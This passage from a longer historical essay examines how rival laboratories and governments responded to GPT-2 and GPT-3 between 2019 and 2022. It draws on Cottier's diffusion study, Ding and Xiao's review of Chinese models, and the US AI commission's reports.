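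Besides building Turing-NLG, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after the GPT-2 announcement. This was far more than any of these models cost to train. GPT-2 was among the work OpenAI could show an investor, and the timing is consistent with a response to it, but Microsoft could also have been motivated by OpenAI's other work or a wish to sell cloud computing. Owning a share of the leading company also reduces the need to compete with it.

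So companies did follow quickly. They treated larger language models as a natural extension of their existing research, which they could do because the next increase in size was cheap by their standards. They also learned less from it than one might expect. Gwern later recalled that the performance of these successors to GPT-2 had made him suspect that the gains from size were starting to level off, and that models much larger still would be hard to justify. GPT-3 proved him wrong in 2020, but he was an unusually attentive observer, and a research manager with the same results and a budget to defend could easily have drawn the same conclusion.

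### How governments heard the warning

OpenAI's announcement urged governments to monitor the spread of AI and its effects on society, and to measure how fast its capabilities were advancing. Willison (2024), in *3rd June 2024*, reports that Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI, still stood by this recommendation five years later, but warned against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present.

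President Trump signed the main American policy document of that month, an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI, on 11 February 2019. He signed it three days before OpenAI announced GPT-2, so it was not a response to the model, though someone who saw only the month on both documents might easily think it was.

In June 2019 the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings made with AI. OpenAI testified and also discussed synthetic text. GPT-2 very likely helped the company get invited, but concern about deepfakes was older. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February, it already mentioned proposals to penalise the misuse of deepfakes. The hearing would probably have taken place without GPT-2, but with less discussion of text.

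OpenAI also talked to officials privately. Clark gave a talk at the Global Engagement Center, a State Department office that worked against foreign disinformation, and the company consulted policymakers in defence and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues mention in a single sentence that "several governments have experimented with GPT-2 and other language models". They name no country and give no date, so the remark can't count as evidence of a response, but it does indicate that some governments had noticed GPT-2. Some people who followed China closely knew about the model before it was announced. Kai-Fu Lee, one of the best-known investors in Chinese AI, commented on a draft of the announcement, as did Jeffrey Ding, who had written the study of China's AI policy a year earlier.

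These officials heard a warning about misuse from the developer. Sputnik frightened Americans because a rival had something they lacked, whereas GPT-2 was frightening because anybody might soon have it. A government does not reduce the problem of fake text by producing more of it. The natural remedies are detectors, rules for online platforms, and a public that trusts less of what it reads. In the earlier arithmetic, the warning could greatly raise the value of a defence without much changing V, the value of owning a bigger language model.

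Howard disputed part of this. He thought the likeliest abuser was a foreign power trying to sway an election, and that the only practical defence was to use the same tools to detect and counter its propaganda. Grover's developers had similar reasons for releasing large generators, since the best detector of a model's fake news in their tests was the model itself. In OpenAI's experiments, however, a detector built on a different kind of network did better than one of equal capacity built on GPT-2. Even if Howard was right, a government would have needed only a model about as good as GPT-2, which he estimated cost around $100,000, so it would not have needed a crash programme.

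OpenAI's emphasis on fake news may only partly explain why governments stayed calm. GPT-2 wrote about fires burning under water, drifted off topic, and produced a reasonable passage about half the time on subjects common in its training data. A defence ministry that had never heard the warnings about fake news could have tried the model and found no use for it. Governments might have stayed just as calm if OpenAI had presented GPT-2 as the first step towards a general-purpose machine, because in 2019 they would have had to take it on trust that the remaining steps would follow.

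## GPT-3, 2020–2022: why rival laboratories were slow to follow

OpenAI announced GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, on 28 May 2020. Several companies had the computers, money and engineers to build a similar model, and OpenAI's paper described the design. Yet about a year passed before any of them announced a model of similar scale. DeepMind, by then owned by Google, finished a better model after seven months but did not announce it for another year.

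### What the paper revealed

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2, but its design was not new. Gwern called it an obsolete architecture from early 2018, trained in a crude way on text from the internet. However, people could use it in a new way. To have GPT-3 unscramble anagrams, a user could type a few scrambled words with their solutions into the prompt (the text that the model continues), then add one for the model to solve. This involved no further training, so the parameters did not change. GPT-3 could also do arithmetic, translate, and answer word analogies from American college admission tests this way.

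A company could now pay once for a model like GPT-3 and then apply it to tasks that nobody had in mind during training.

The paper also showed how performance depended on size. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers had published measurements in which a model's prediction error fell along a smooth curve as computing power, data and parameters increased. GPT-3 tested whether the curve would hold for a much larger model, and it did. Gwern gives the formula as

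L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and C is the computing used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10^15 operations a second for a whole day. GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. Because the exponent is so small, each tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by only about a tenth, but this continues for as long as the curve holds. The table extends the curve beyond GPT-3. Its costs start from $5 million, a common estimate in 2020 for GPT-3's training, and do not allow for computing getting cheaper.

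| Computing, compared with GPT-3 | Predicted loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.73 | $5 million |
| 10 times | 1.55 | $50 million |
| 100 times | 1.39 | $500 million |
| 1,000 times | 1.24 | $5 billion |

The GPT-3 paper showed rivals that the method still worked at 100 times the size of GPT-2, where Gwern and others had expected the gains to fade. Its scaling curve also gave them good reason to think that a bigger budget would buy a better model, which is more definite evidence than most research managers can offer when they ask for funding.

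But the curve predicts loss, which isn't what customers pay for. Gwern asked what new abilities a further 30% reduction would bring, and said that neither he nor anyone he knew of could answer. OpenAI's researchers also expected the curve to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times the compute used to train GPT-3. In the earlier arithmetic, p was now close to 1 for a copy of GPT-3 and fairly high for a somewhat larger successor, but readers still had to guess V, the value of owning that successor.

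### A muted reception

OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper quietly. An employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held it back for months, partly out of concern about speeding up progress towards very powerful AI. The team tried to avoid hype in writing the paper, and OpenAI did not publish the kind of blog post that usually accompanied its big results.

Many researchers were unimpressed by GPT-3. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern recalls "much scoffing" at the waste of training such a huge model for moderate gains in test scores. He sums up the consensus with the title of one critique, "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper".

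Interest took off only after OpenAI let selected outsiders use the model through an online service. Until 11 July, Google searches for GPT-3 ran at 1 or 2% of their peak, which came in the week of 19 July. Shevlane collected about 63,000 Twitter posts from the middle of that month, when the paper had been public for seven weeks, and found that the most popular ones showed GPT-3 writing working software. Readers found this harder to dismiss than the paper's tables of scores. Gwern remarked that nothing in the standard test results would have led anyone to expect the writing he was getting from the model.

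Even specialists who read the GPT-3 paper could understand the model's size, method and cost but misjudge its usefulness. American officials had made a similar mistake about satellites in the 1940s, though at that time no satellite existed for them to test.

### Two predictions from 2020

Gwern did not expect OpenAI's rivals to follow GPT-3 quickly. He wrote that Google and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people, but did not believe in the scaling hypothesis as some of OpenAI's leaders did. His argument about hardware was good, since by his figures GPT-3 had used only about twice as much computing as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go.

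He attributed the lack of belief partly to each laboratory's circumstances. He thought DeepMind's leaders expected to reach human-level AI by reproducing the brain's abilities one at a time. They would spend heavily on enlarging a design, but only once they had found the right one for a given ability, and they had no need to gamble because Google would keep funding them. Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory, preferred work that might soon improve a product such as Google Translate. OpenAI had neither DeepMind's funding nor its staff and could not have won by DeepMind's method, so it risked little by betting on size.

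On 26 October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern found that no dense model besides GPT-3 had passed even the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's older Turing-NLG. A dense model uses all its parameters on every word. Some other designs use only a fraction of them at a time, so their parameter counts can make them look more impressive than they are.

In late July 2020, Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, predicted in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months". He feared that companies could already build AI capable of transforming the economy, a situation he called an overhang.

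Jones based his argument on budgets. He estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development, and about as much again on buildings and equipment. A company could spend $1 billion on a model 100 times larger and use only 5% of one year's research budget. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that Jones thought was further from the market.

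He also went through what might get in the way:

- Linking 500,000 graphics cards is much harder than linking 500.
- GPT-3 had needed cards worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so several companies attempting 100 times as much could use up the supply.
- If many companies built such models, competition could drive the profits towards zero.

Jones doubted that competition would matter much while there was so much human work to replace. But he accepted that networking and chip supply problems might take more than a few months to solve, which was already hard to reconcile with his forecast.

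About nine months later, a reader asked Jones how he now saw the post. He replied that it seemed "pretty 'shrill'" and that events had fallen well short of his fears. He still thought something ten times larger might appear within 18 months, but a hundredfold increase looked very unlikely. He still believed in the overhang, since companies could have afforded far bigger projects. But he said he had wrongly assumed that other people were as shaken by GPT-3 as he was. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it, even among people who seemed primed to do so. Persuading the people who controlled budgets had proved much harder than he expected.

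Gwern and Jones agreed that rival laboratories had the money and machines to follow GPT-3. They disagreed about whether a published result would be enough to make executives use them. Gwern doubted it would, and by the spring of 2021 that doubt seemed justified.

### Nine case studies

The most detailed account of what rivals did is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote during a fellowship at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. He did most of the research between April and August 2022. He studied nine models in depth, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had experience developing large language models.

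Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it is dense, learned by predicting text, and took at least 10^23 operations to train. Seven of his nine models qualify. The two exceptions, the Chinese model PanGu-alpha and GPT-NeoX-20B, were clearly weaker than GPT-3. He calls a model a "replication" only if it has the same architecture as the original, was trained from scratch, and has test scores within 2% of the original's.

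By that definition most followers were not replicating GPT-3 at all. They made a larger model, or one for another language, or changed how it divided up text. Cottier suggests that they did this because a near copy earns little credit, while a variation can be more useful and is easier to publish. In a wider survey he found a dozen GPT-3-like models besides GPT-3 itself by September 2022. These are some of them:

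| Model | Developer | Parameters | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | 204 billion | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | 178 billion | August 2021 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | 245 billion | October 2021 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | October 2021 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2021 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu (China) | 260 billion | December 2021 |
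| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | April 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | May 2022 |

Some of these models may not have been as good as GPT-3. Cottier was only 50% confident that HyperCLOVA was, for example, because Naver had published so little about it.

Cottier's two headline figures are seven months, the time DeepMind took to produce a better model than GPT-3, and 23 months, the time until someone openly trying to replicate GPT-3 succeeded. Meta did so with OPT-175B. The gap between the figures partly reflects how Cottier measured them. The seven months end when DeepMind finished training, but the 23 months end when Meta published, about four months after it finished training. OPT-175B also only just counts as a replication, because it scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, and Cottier's limit was 2%. He admits that this limit is somewhat arbitrary. With a slightly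 stricter one, nobody in his study would have replicated GPT-3.

Copying had become much cheaper by then. The table gives Cottier's estimates, with the ranges that he was 90% confident contained the true figure.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
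| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the saving came from better chips. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which can be up to six times as efficient for this work as the V100 that OpenAI had used. A company willing to wait two years could train its own equivalent of GPT-3 for about an eighth of what OpenAI had spent on computing. This was a good reason to wait, unless being early was worth tens of millions of dollars.

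### Who lacked computing power

Cottier concludes that the main obstacle for followers was generally getting enough computing power. In a typical project, it cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with a range of 3 to 81 times. Collecting the training text cost less than salaries, and OpenAI's paper had already supplied most of the ideas. Expertise was the second obstacle. A developer with only $2 million for computing would have needed the skills and equipment of the world's top three to seven laboratories. With $10 million, a developer could have afforded more mistakes, and about four people with two years' full-time experience between them might have managed.

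Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model from those two years came from a company focused on machine learning with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one. No university or volunteer group had built one alone.

EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, came closest. It formed in July 2020 to replicate GPT-3 for public use, and most of its early members were software engineers and hobbyists. Connor Leahy, a founder and the Munich student who had tried to replicate GPT-2, said in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3* that the group had started as "something of a joke" on an online chat server. Its founders hoped to deliver a model similar to GPT-3 as early as August 2021.

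They missed that date. In January 2022 the group finished GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters and used less than a third as much computing as GPT-3. CoreWeave, a new cloud computing company, provided the graphics cards for free because it wanted to test its hardware and learn what customers like the group needed. Sid Black, who did most of the work, estimated a 40 to 50% chance that the team had the skill to build a full GPT-3 and lacked only the computing power. Cottier thought this too confident, since a larger model would have brought problems the team never faced.

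At least some members also had doubts about going further. According to one participant, some stopped short partly to avoid racing. This is a single account, and the group never had enough graphics cards for a full-size model, so it is hard to know whether these doubts changed the outcome. But people can decide not to pursue a milestone because they see what it makes possible.

### Who lacked conviction

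Cottier judges that the computing power, engineering skill and data needed for a GPT-3-like model were "already well within" the capacity of Google and DeepMind. In Cottier's view, before GPT-3 they did not understand how useful such models are and how predictably they improve with size. Gwern's diagnosis was similar, but Cottier had two more years of evidence and had talked to some of the people involved.

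Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked with language models, told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to build an equivalent of GPT-3 even before OpenAI did, but that she was not sure it would have been a priority. Cottier estimated that Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, with PaLM.

AI21 Labs had raised about $34.5 million by the time it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo, so a training run of the kind that Cottier estimates cost millions of dollars was a huge commitment. For Google, the $12 million that he estimates for GPT-3's final run would have been less than a thousandth of its annual research budget, according to Jones's figures. If money had been the main constraint for the largest firms, Google should have been far ahead of AI21, but AI21 announced its model eight months before Google announced PaLM.

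Google's size may even have worked against it. A start-up that sells text generation has an obvious use for a better text generator, while a company with a profitable search engine has to find one. V would then be higher for the smaller firm, even with the same p and nearly the same C.

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the factors that sped followers up, followed by free computing from sponsors and then open-source software for training large models. The sponsors included CoreWeave and French state agencies, which helped pay for a model called BLOOM. The most important software was Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which began as the code for the company's enlarged version of GPT-2. Free computing and software made it cheaper or easier to train a model like GPT-3. Publicity did neither, so it must have worked mainly by convincing people that such a model was worth having.

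But the evidence for ranking publicity first is thin. Cottier says he is very uncertain whether the excitement strongly influenced decisions at particular leading laboratories. He estimates that GPT-3 sped up work on larger models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

To reach that figure, he first estimated when experts would have expected a model of GPT-3's scale. The average trend in training computing pointed to a date 25 months after GPT-3 appeared. Allowing for the fact that leading models often use ten times the average, the gap was only two months, and one researcher's impression suggested about a year. Cottier gave these estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%, which works out at 11 months:

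0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9

He then reduced this to six, partly because Turc told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. The starting points ranged from two months to 25, so the estimate can't be very precise. GPT-3 very likely sped up the big laboratories' work, but it is unclear by how much.

### Gopher, the response nobody could see

DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, in a Google data centre in the US state of Georgia. The training took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, nearly twice as many as GPT-3's. DeepMind did not publish its results until December 2021, when it reported that Gopher had beaten the best existing results on 100 tasks, or 81% of those it was compared on.

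These dates weaken Gwern's claim that DeepMind lacked the conviction to train a rival to GPT-3. He was right in October 2020 that no rival existed, but DeepMind began training one the next month and must have been preparing to do so while he was writing. A reader of Jones's post had asked in 2020 what had stopped Google and DeepMind from already training such models in private. Gwern replied that, as far as he could tell, they had no such models because they did not believe in the scaling hypothesis.

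Jones was misled too. DeepMind had finished Gopher about four months before he conceded in 2021 that events had fallen short of his fears. His forecast would still have been wrong if he had known, because he had expected 100 times GPT-3's scale and Gopher used less than twice its computing. But he would have known that at least one big laboratory had reacted within months, as he had predicted.

Gopher was partly a response to GPT-3, which sped up DeepMind's existing plan to scale up language models, but the size of that effect is harder to judge. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that the scaling began soon after he arrived. DeepMind wanted the models for research on making AI safe, he said, but GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The Gopher paper also cites GPT-3 as an inspiration. Cottier could not tell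 whether the push came from early inside knowledge of GPT-3, from the GPT-3 paper or from the publicity that followed.

Irving's account also complicates the idea that the top laboratories lacked insight, because at least some people at DeepMind saw the potential of large language models before May 2020. Cottier acknowledges this elsewhere in his study, suggesting that researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI may have been about equally aware of that potential and that OpenAI was simply more willing to bet on it. If so, GPT-3 helped DeepMind's researchers win an argument with whoever allocated the computers more than it taught them something new.

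DeepMind was not slow either. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 took 92 days from the start of the project to a finished model, and that OPT-175B took 78. DeepMind's seven months is not much longer, given that it also had to decide to build a larger model. Google took 18 months, which looks more like hesitation.

Irving said that DeepMind withheld Gopher's code and parameters to limit the spread of things that could cause harm. Cottier guesses that it delayed the paper for the same reason, and thinks the paper could have appeared nine months earlier. If Irving's explanation is complete, fear of being overtaken had little to do with why DeepMind took a year to announce Gopher. OpenAI had also held back GPT-3. Cottier's best guess is that its training ended in October 2019, seven months before the announcement. DeepMind was 19 months behind OpenAI by publication date, but only about 14 months behind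 by the date training ended.

The other companies' efforts to follow GPT-3 were also hard to see from outside. Naver introduced supercomputers in October 2020, when Gwern was looking for a successor to GPT-3 and finding none, and it announced HyperCLOVA the following May. Such projects take several months, so most companies that announced GPT-3-like models in 2021 had probably started work while outsiders still saw no sign of it.

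In 2020 Gwern proposed, as a test, to watch whether organisations beyond "the usual suspects", such as Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and Facebook, began building very large models or kept dismissing them. By the end of 2021 Naver, AI21 and Inspur had all begun building them. In 2022 he acknowledged that DeepMind and Google Brain had "moved enormously towards scaling".

He was more accurate about the size of the response. Companies matched GPT-3 and went somewhat beyond it, but none is known to have tried anything 100 times larger in those two years. One possible reason, though it cannot explain the lack of attempts in 2020 or 2021, is that developers learned in March 2022 that sheer size was a poor way to spend the money. That month DeepMind published results for Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more text, which clearly outperformed Gopher with the same amount of computing. By Cottier's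 calculation, a developer using this approach could match GPT-3 with only 15 billion parameters and a third of the computing.

The difference in cost explains more. Matching GPT-3 cost a few million or tens of millions of dollars, which a laboratory director at a large company could probably spend without asking the board. A model 100 times larger would have cost about $1 billion. The case for building it rested on a curve that its discoverers expected to fail well before that point, and nobody could name in advance the abilities the model would gain. Building Gopher therefore required much less conviction than doing what Jones predicted.

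## GPT-3, 2020–2022: what governments did instead

Any government that funds science could have paid for its own GPT-3, which by Cottier's estimate cost OpenAI about $49 million in computing. Yet no state is known to have begun a crash programme in language models in the two and a half years between GPT-3's appearance and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. State-backed laboratories in China built several language models, French agencies paid for the computing behind another, and American officials mentioned GPT-3 in reports on AI policy. The most drastic step any of these governments took to hold back a rival in AI came in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, citing weapons and surveillance.

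### China's state-backed laboratories

*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) reviews 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022, selected as the most significant by parameter count and training compute. It records who built and funded each one, what hardware the developers used and how well the model performed. It also draws on interviews with researchers at leading Chinese laboratories and on discussion of the models in the press, on WeChat and on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Several of the 26 produce images or video, and one took only minutes to train on a single graphics card, so China had far fewer than 26 rivals to GPT-3.

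Ding and Xiao found that the Chinese government played a much larger part than Western governments did, mainly through three laboratories. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit institute sponsored by the Ministry of Science and Technology and by Beijing's government and party committee. It brings together professors from the city's main universities and executives from companies such as Baidu and Xiaomi. The other two are Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou and Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen. At least one of the three helped develop 11 of the 26 models. China had usually paid for research through grants from its National Natural Science Foundation, but these laboratories often fund or build expensive systems directly. Ding and Xiao call the state's funding for computing significant but give no total.

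China set up Zhejiang Lab in September 2017, Peng Cheng Lab in March 2018 and BAAI in November 2018, all before GPT-2, so GPT-3 was not the reason for creating them. At most, it changed what they worked on. BAAI and Tsinghua University released the first language model of their Wu Dao series on 1 December 2020, six months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. It had 2.6 billion parameters, more than GPT-2 but about a seventieth of GPT-3's. At BAAI's 2021 conference, the developers compared the next series, Wu Dao 2.0, with GPT-3 and with models from Google and Microsoft. Researchers routinely compare a new model with the best-known old one, so this is only modest evidence that they built Wu Dao 2.0 because of GPT-3.

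Wu Dao 2.0 got a lot of attention abroad because BAAI announced it had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. English-language reports called it the largest language model ever trained, but Ding and Xiao think they exaggerated. Wu Dao 2.0 was a set of separate models for text, images and combinations of the two, and no paper clearly describes one with 1.75 trillion parameters. The main language model in the set came in a dense version with 11 billion parameters and a version with 198 billion that used only some of them at a time.

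The table compares the computing behind several of the Chinese language models with GPT-3's, based on Ding and Xiao's figures.

| Model | Released | State-backed laboratory | Parameters | Training computing (GPT-3 = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Wu Dao language model | December 2020 | BAAI | 2.6 billion | 0.2% |
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | Peng Cheng Lab | 207 billion | about 20% |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | none listed | 245 billion | about 112% |
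| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | Peng Cheng Lab | 260 billion | 13% or 100% |

Huawei developed PanGu-α with Peng Cheng Lab, Peking University and a company called Recurrent AI. The team trained it on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend processors but stopped after 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 300 billion for GPT-3. Alibaba planned to train a smaller model, PLUG, for 120 days but stopped after 35. Ding and Xiao conclude that a shortage of computing held back the performance of some Chinese models. If Beijing had considered these projects urgent, it could have helped the teams finish their training runs.

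Baidu built ERNIE 3.0 Titan with computing support from Peng Cheng Lab. Baidu's researchers estimated that the training took 3,634 petaflop/s-days, almost the same as GPT-3's, but Ding and Xiao also list a figure less than a seventh as large. On the lower figure, Titan would fall short of the 10^23 operations that Cottier requires of a GPT-3-like model. The clearest match in computing was Yuan 1.0, whose developers at the server manufacturer Inspur compared its training with GPT-3's. In August 2022, a little over two years after GPT-3, Tsinghua, BAAI and the start-up Zhipu released GLM-130B, which Cottier thought was probably the better model.

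Some people in Chinese AI did talk as though they were in a race. OpenAI did not offer GPT-3 to users in China, and a BAAI expert warned in a 2021 video that if language models became a strategic resource, such restrictions could amount to a "technological blockade". He likened training large models to an arms race and said BAAI had a duty to release its own. Ding and Xiao found this kind of nationalism widespread in Chinese media, where anxiety about being shut out mixed with pride in domestic models. Huawei and Baidu advertised their use of Chinese hardware, but only three of the 26 teams explicitly said they had trained without Nvidia's chips.

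The BAAI expert's institute stood to gain if the government took his warning seriously. His remarks show that GPT-3 motivated some Chinese researchers, but China's leaders had different plans for the country's technology companies.

### Beijing's campaign against its technology companies

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, divides recent Chinese AI policy into periods. In the "Go-Go Era", from 2017 to early 2020, the government invested heavily and regulated little. In the "Crackdown Era", from early 2020 to late 2022, it reasserted control over the technology industry. In their account, the next period, when China tried to catch up with American companies, begins with ChatGPT.

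The crackdown began before OpenAI announced GPT-3 and continued afterward with no apparent change. Regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. In 2021, they also fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices in the same month that the company announced PLUG. The fine was more than 50 times what OpenAI spent on computing for GPT-3, by Cottier's estimate. A government that wanted Alibaba to overtake OpenAI would have had good reason to fine it less.

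Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders could be strict because they were confident about AI. Many in the party believed China had largely caught up with the United States in important areas and perhaps passed it. Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, and the country published more AI research than any other. The economy also grew by 8.4% in 2021, so the leadership could accept some damage to the industry.

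GPT-3, an English-language text generator from California, did little to weaken this confidence. According to Singer and Sheehan, officials before 2020 thought of AI mainly as a collection of applications, such as surveillance cameras and speech recognition, and did not yet see the potential of models that generate text or images. China was doing very well in those applications. V in the earlier arithmetic includes the harm of being behind, and these officials did not think they were behind.

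The Ministry of Science and Technology had run AI policy in the boom years and was one of BAAI's sponsors. From 2020 it lost ground to the Cyberspace Administration of China, whose original job was to manage what people could read and see online. The officials closest to Wu Dao were therefore losing influence to regulators who saw AI mostly as a threat to the party's control of information.

The rules on recommendation algorithms from China's Cyberspace Administration took effect in March 2022. They let users turn off personalised feeds and required platforms to spread "positive energy". The agency's rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023. Both grew out of worries that had emerged by early 2020, so GPT-3 prompted neither. The officials who thought about generated content saw it mainly as something to control, as officials in Washington had with GPT-2.

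Singer and Sheehan wrote in 2025, and their theory that Beijing tightens control whenever it feels technologically strong may make the crackdown look more coherent than it was at the time. Still, the publicly documented fines and investigations are hard to reconcile with a leadership that felt it was losing a race to build language models.

### France and South Korea

In July 2022 a collaboration called BigScience released BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. French state research agencies contributed computing worth about $3 million. BLOOM is the clearest European case of public funding for a model of this size.

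The initiative came mainly from outside the government. Hugging Face, the company that had chosen not to publish some of its models after GPT-2, seems to have been mostly responsible for starting and developing BLOOM. Hundreds of researchers joined, many of them academics who could not otherwise have worked on such a large model. The French agencies supported a project others had proposed, as they regularly do for scientists who need a supercomputer.

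BLOOM's developers trained it to write in 46 human languages, including French, while GPT-3 had learned mostly from English text. Language was clearly part of the purpose. National sovereignty is a less convincing motive, because the team published the model for anyone to download, including any foreign competitors. French officials may well have liked having a European alternative to GPT-3, but a $3 million grant is little evidence that they thought it vital.

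Cottier doubted that larger sums would follow. In 2022 he estimated only a 10% chance that a Western state agency would spend $10 million or more within five years to help an academic group train a large language model. He called this an intuition based on BLOOM alone.

South Korea had a comparable model more than a year earlier. Naver, a private company that runs the country's leading search engine, announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021 and trained it mainly on Korean. It had a clear commercial reason to do so, since its users search and write in Korean and GPT-3 had seen very little of the language. A wish to keep Korea independent of American technology would also have been a reason to build the model, and HyperCLOVA alone can't show which motive mattered more, but the commercial one is enough to explain the project. HyperCLOVA is therefore evidence that GPT-3 prompted a Korean company to act,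 but it isn't evidence about the Korean government either way.

Language may have made it easier for rivals to feel that they were not behind. Most of the Chinese models in Ding and Xiao's review were trained mainly on Chinese text. A company or laboratory could be first in Chinese or Korean with a model no better than GPT-3, while OpenAI remained ahead in English.

### What the American commission said about GPT-3

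In 2018, the US Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose job was to notice advances like GPT-3. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud computing business, and Eric Horvitz, a senior scientist at Microsoft. They could understand the GPT-3 paper or ask someone who could, and they reported to Congress and the president.

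The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence noticed GPT-3 quickly. Its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (October 2020) opens with a letter in which the co-chairs wrote that an "AI-powered text generator" had recently produced paragraphs "as if written by a human". They almost certainly meant GPT-3, though they did not name it. The same paragraph presents it as one of several signs that AI was advancing fast, alongside brain-computer interfaces, an AI-directed "smart bullet" that had shot down a cruise missile, and an AI pilot that had beaten an experienced human in a simulated dogfight.

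The final report came out in March 2021. In its background chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the commissioners wrote that few people five years earlier would have predicted systems whose text is "almost indistinguishable from human prose", citing the GPT-3 paper in a footnote. They used the example to show that AI is difficult to forecast, and did not discuss the scaling curve or what a larger model might do.

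The *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) used a milestone older than GPT-3 as its example of one that had moved governments. It said that a computer's victory at the board game Go had "shocked other nations into action" but had not done the same in the United States. It also said that without something like a major war or terrorist attack to drive it, innovation in national security would need strong leadership. GPT-3 was almost eight months old by then, but the report evidently did not treat it as such a shock.

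In the chapter *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the commissioners called the lack of urgency dangerous and asked Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. The government had spent just under $1 billion in 2020. They pointed out that total federal research spending had risen from 1.3% of the economy in 1957, the year of Sputnik, to 1.86% in 1964, and had fallen to 0.61% by 2017. Congress did not adopt their schedule for AI spending.

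This request is weak evidence of a response to GPT-3. The Commission had already recommended doubling the same budget in the first quarter of 2020, before OpenAI announced the model. It later set a much higher target, but the commissioners mainly cited China's state-led progress and the growing dominance of a few American companies. They also complained that commercial interests were concentrating research too heavily on machine learning, and wanted public money to support a wider range of approaches. If GPT-3 had convinced them that the country needed a much larger model of the same kind, they would probably have made a different request.

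The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) urged the United States to stay "at least two generations ahead of China" in microelectronics, according to *Final Report presents the NSCAI's strategy for winning the artificial intelligence era* (2021), a summary of the commission's report.

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress ordered a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers outside the big companies. A task force report quoted by HPCwire said that GPT-3 "broke barriers at 175 billion parameters", then mentioned a larger model from Google and BAAI's model with 1.75 trillion parameters. The task force was preparing a request for money, and it took BAAI's inflated number at face value.

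The idea for the research resource also predated GPT-3's public release, as the Commission had already proposed a pilot. In its final report, the NAIRR Task Force (2023) presented the resource as a way to close the gap in access between a few companies and everyone else. The plan would cost $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). GPT-3 probably strengthened the argument, because it was an example of research that a university could not afford. But the task force did not finish its plan until after ChatGPT's release, and Congress still had to fund it.

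### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, announced rules that went much further than the measures above. Companies needed a licence to send China the most advanced computing chips or computers containing them, and the Bureau would refuse applications by default. The rules also covered parts for Chinese supercomputers, as well as equipment for making advanced chips. Americans even needed a licence to help Chinese factories make such chips.

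Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, describes the controls as a new approach of "technology containment". Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, had previewed the approach in a speech three weeks earlier.

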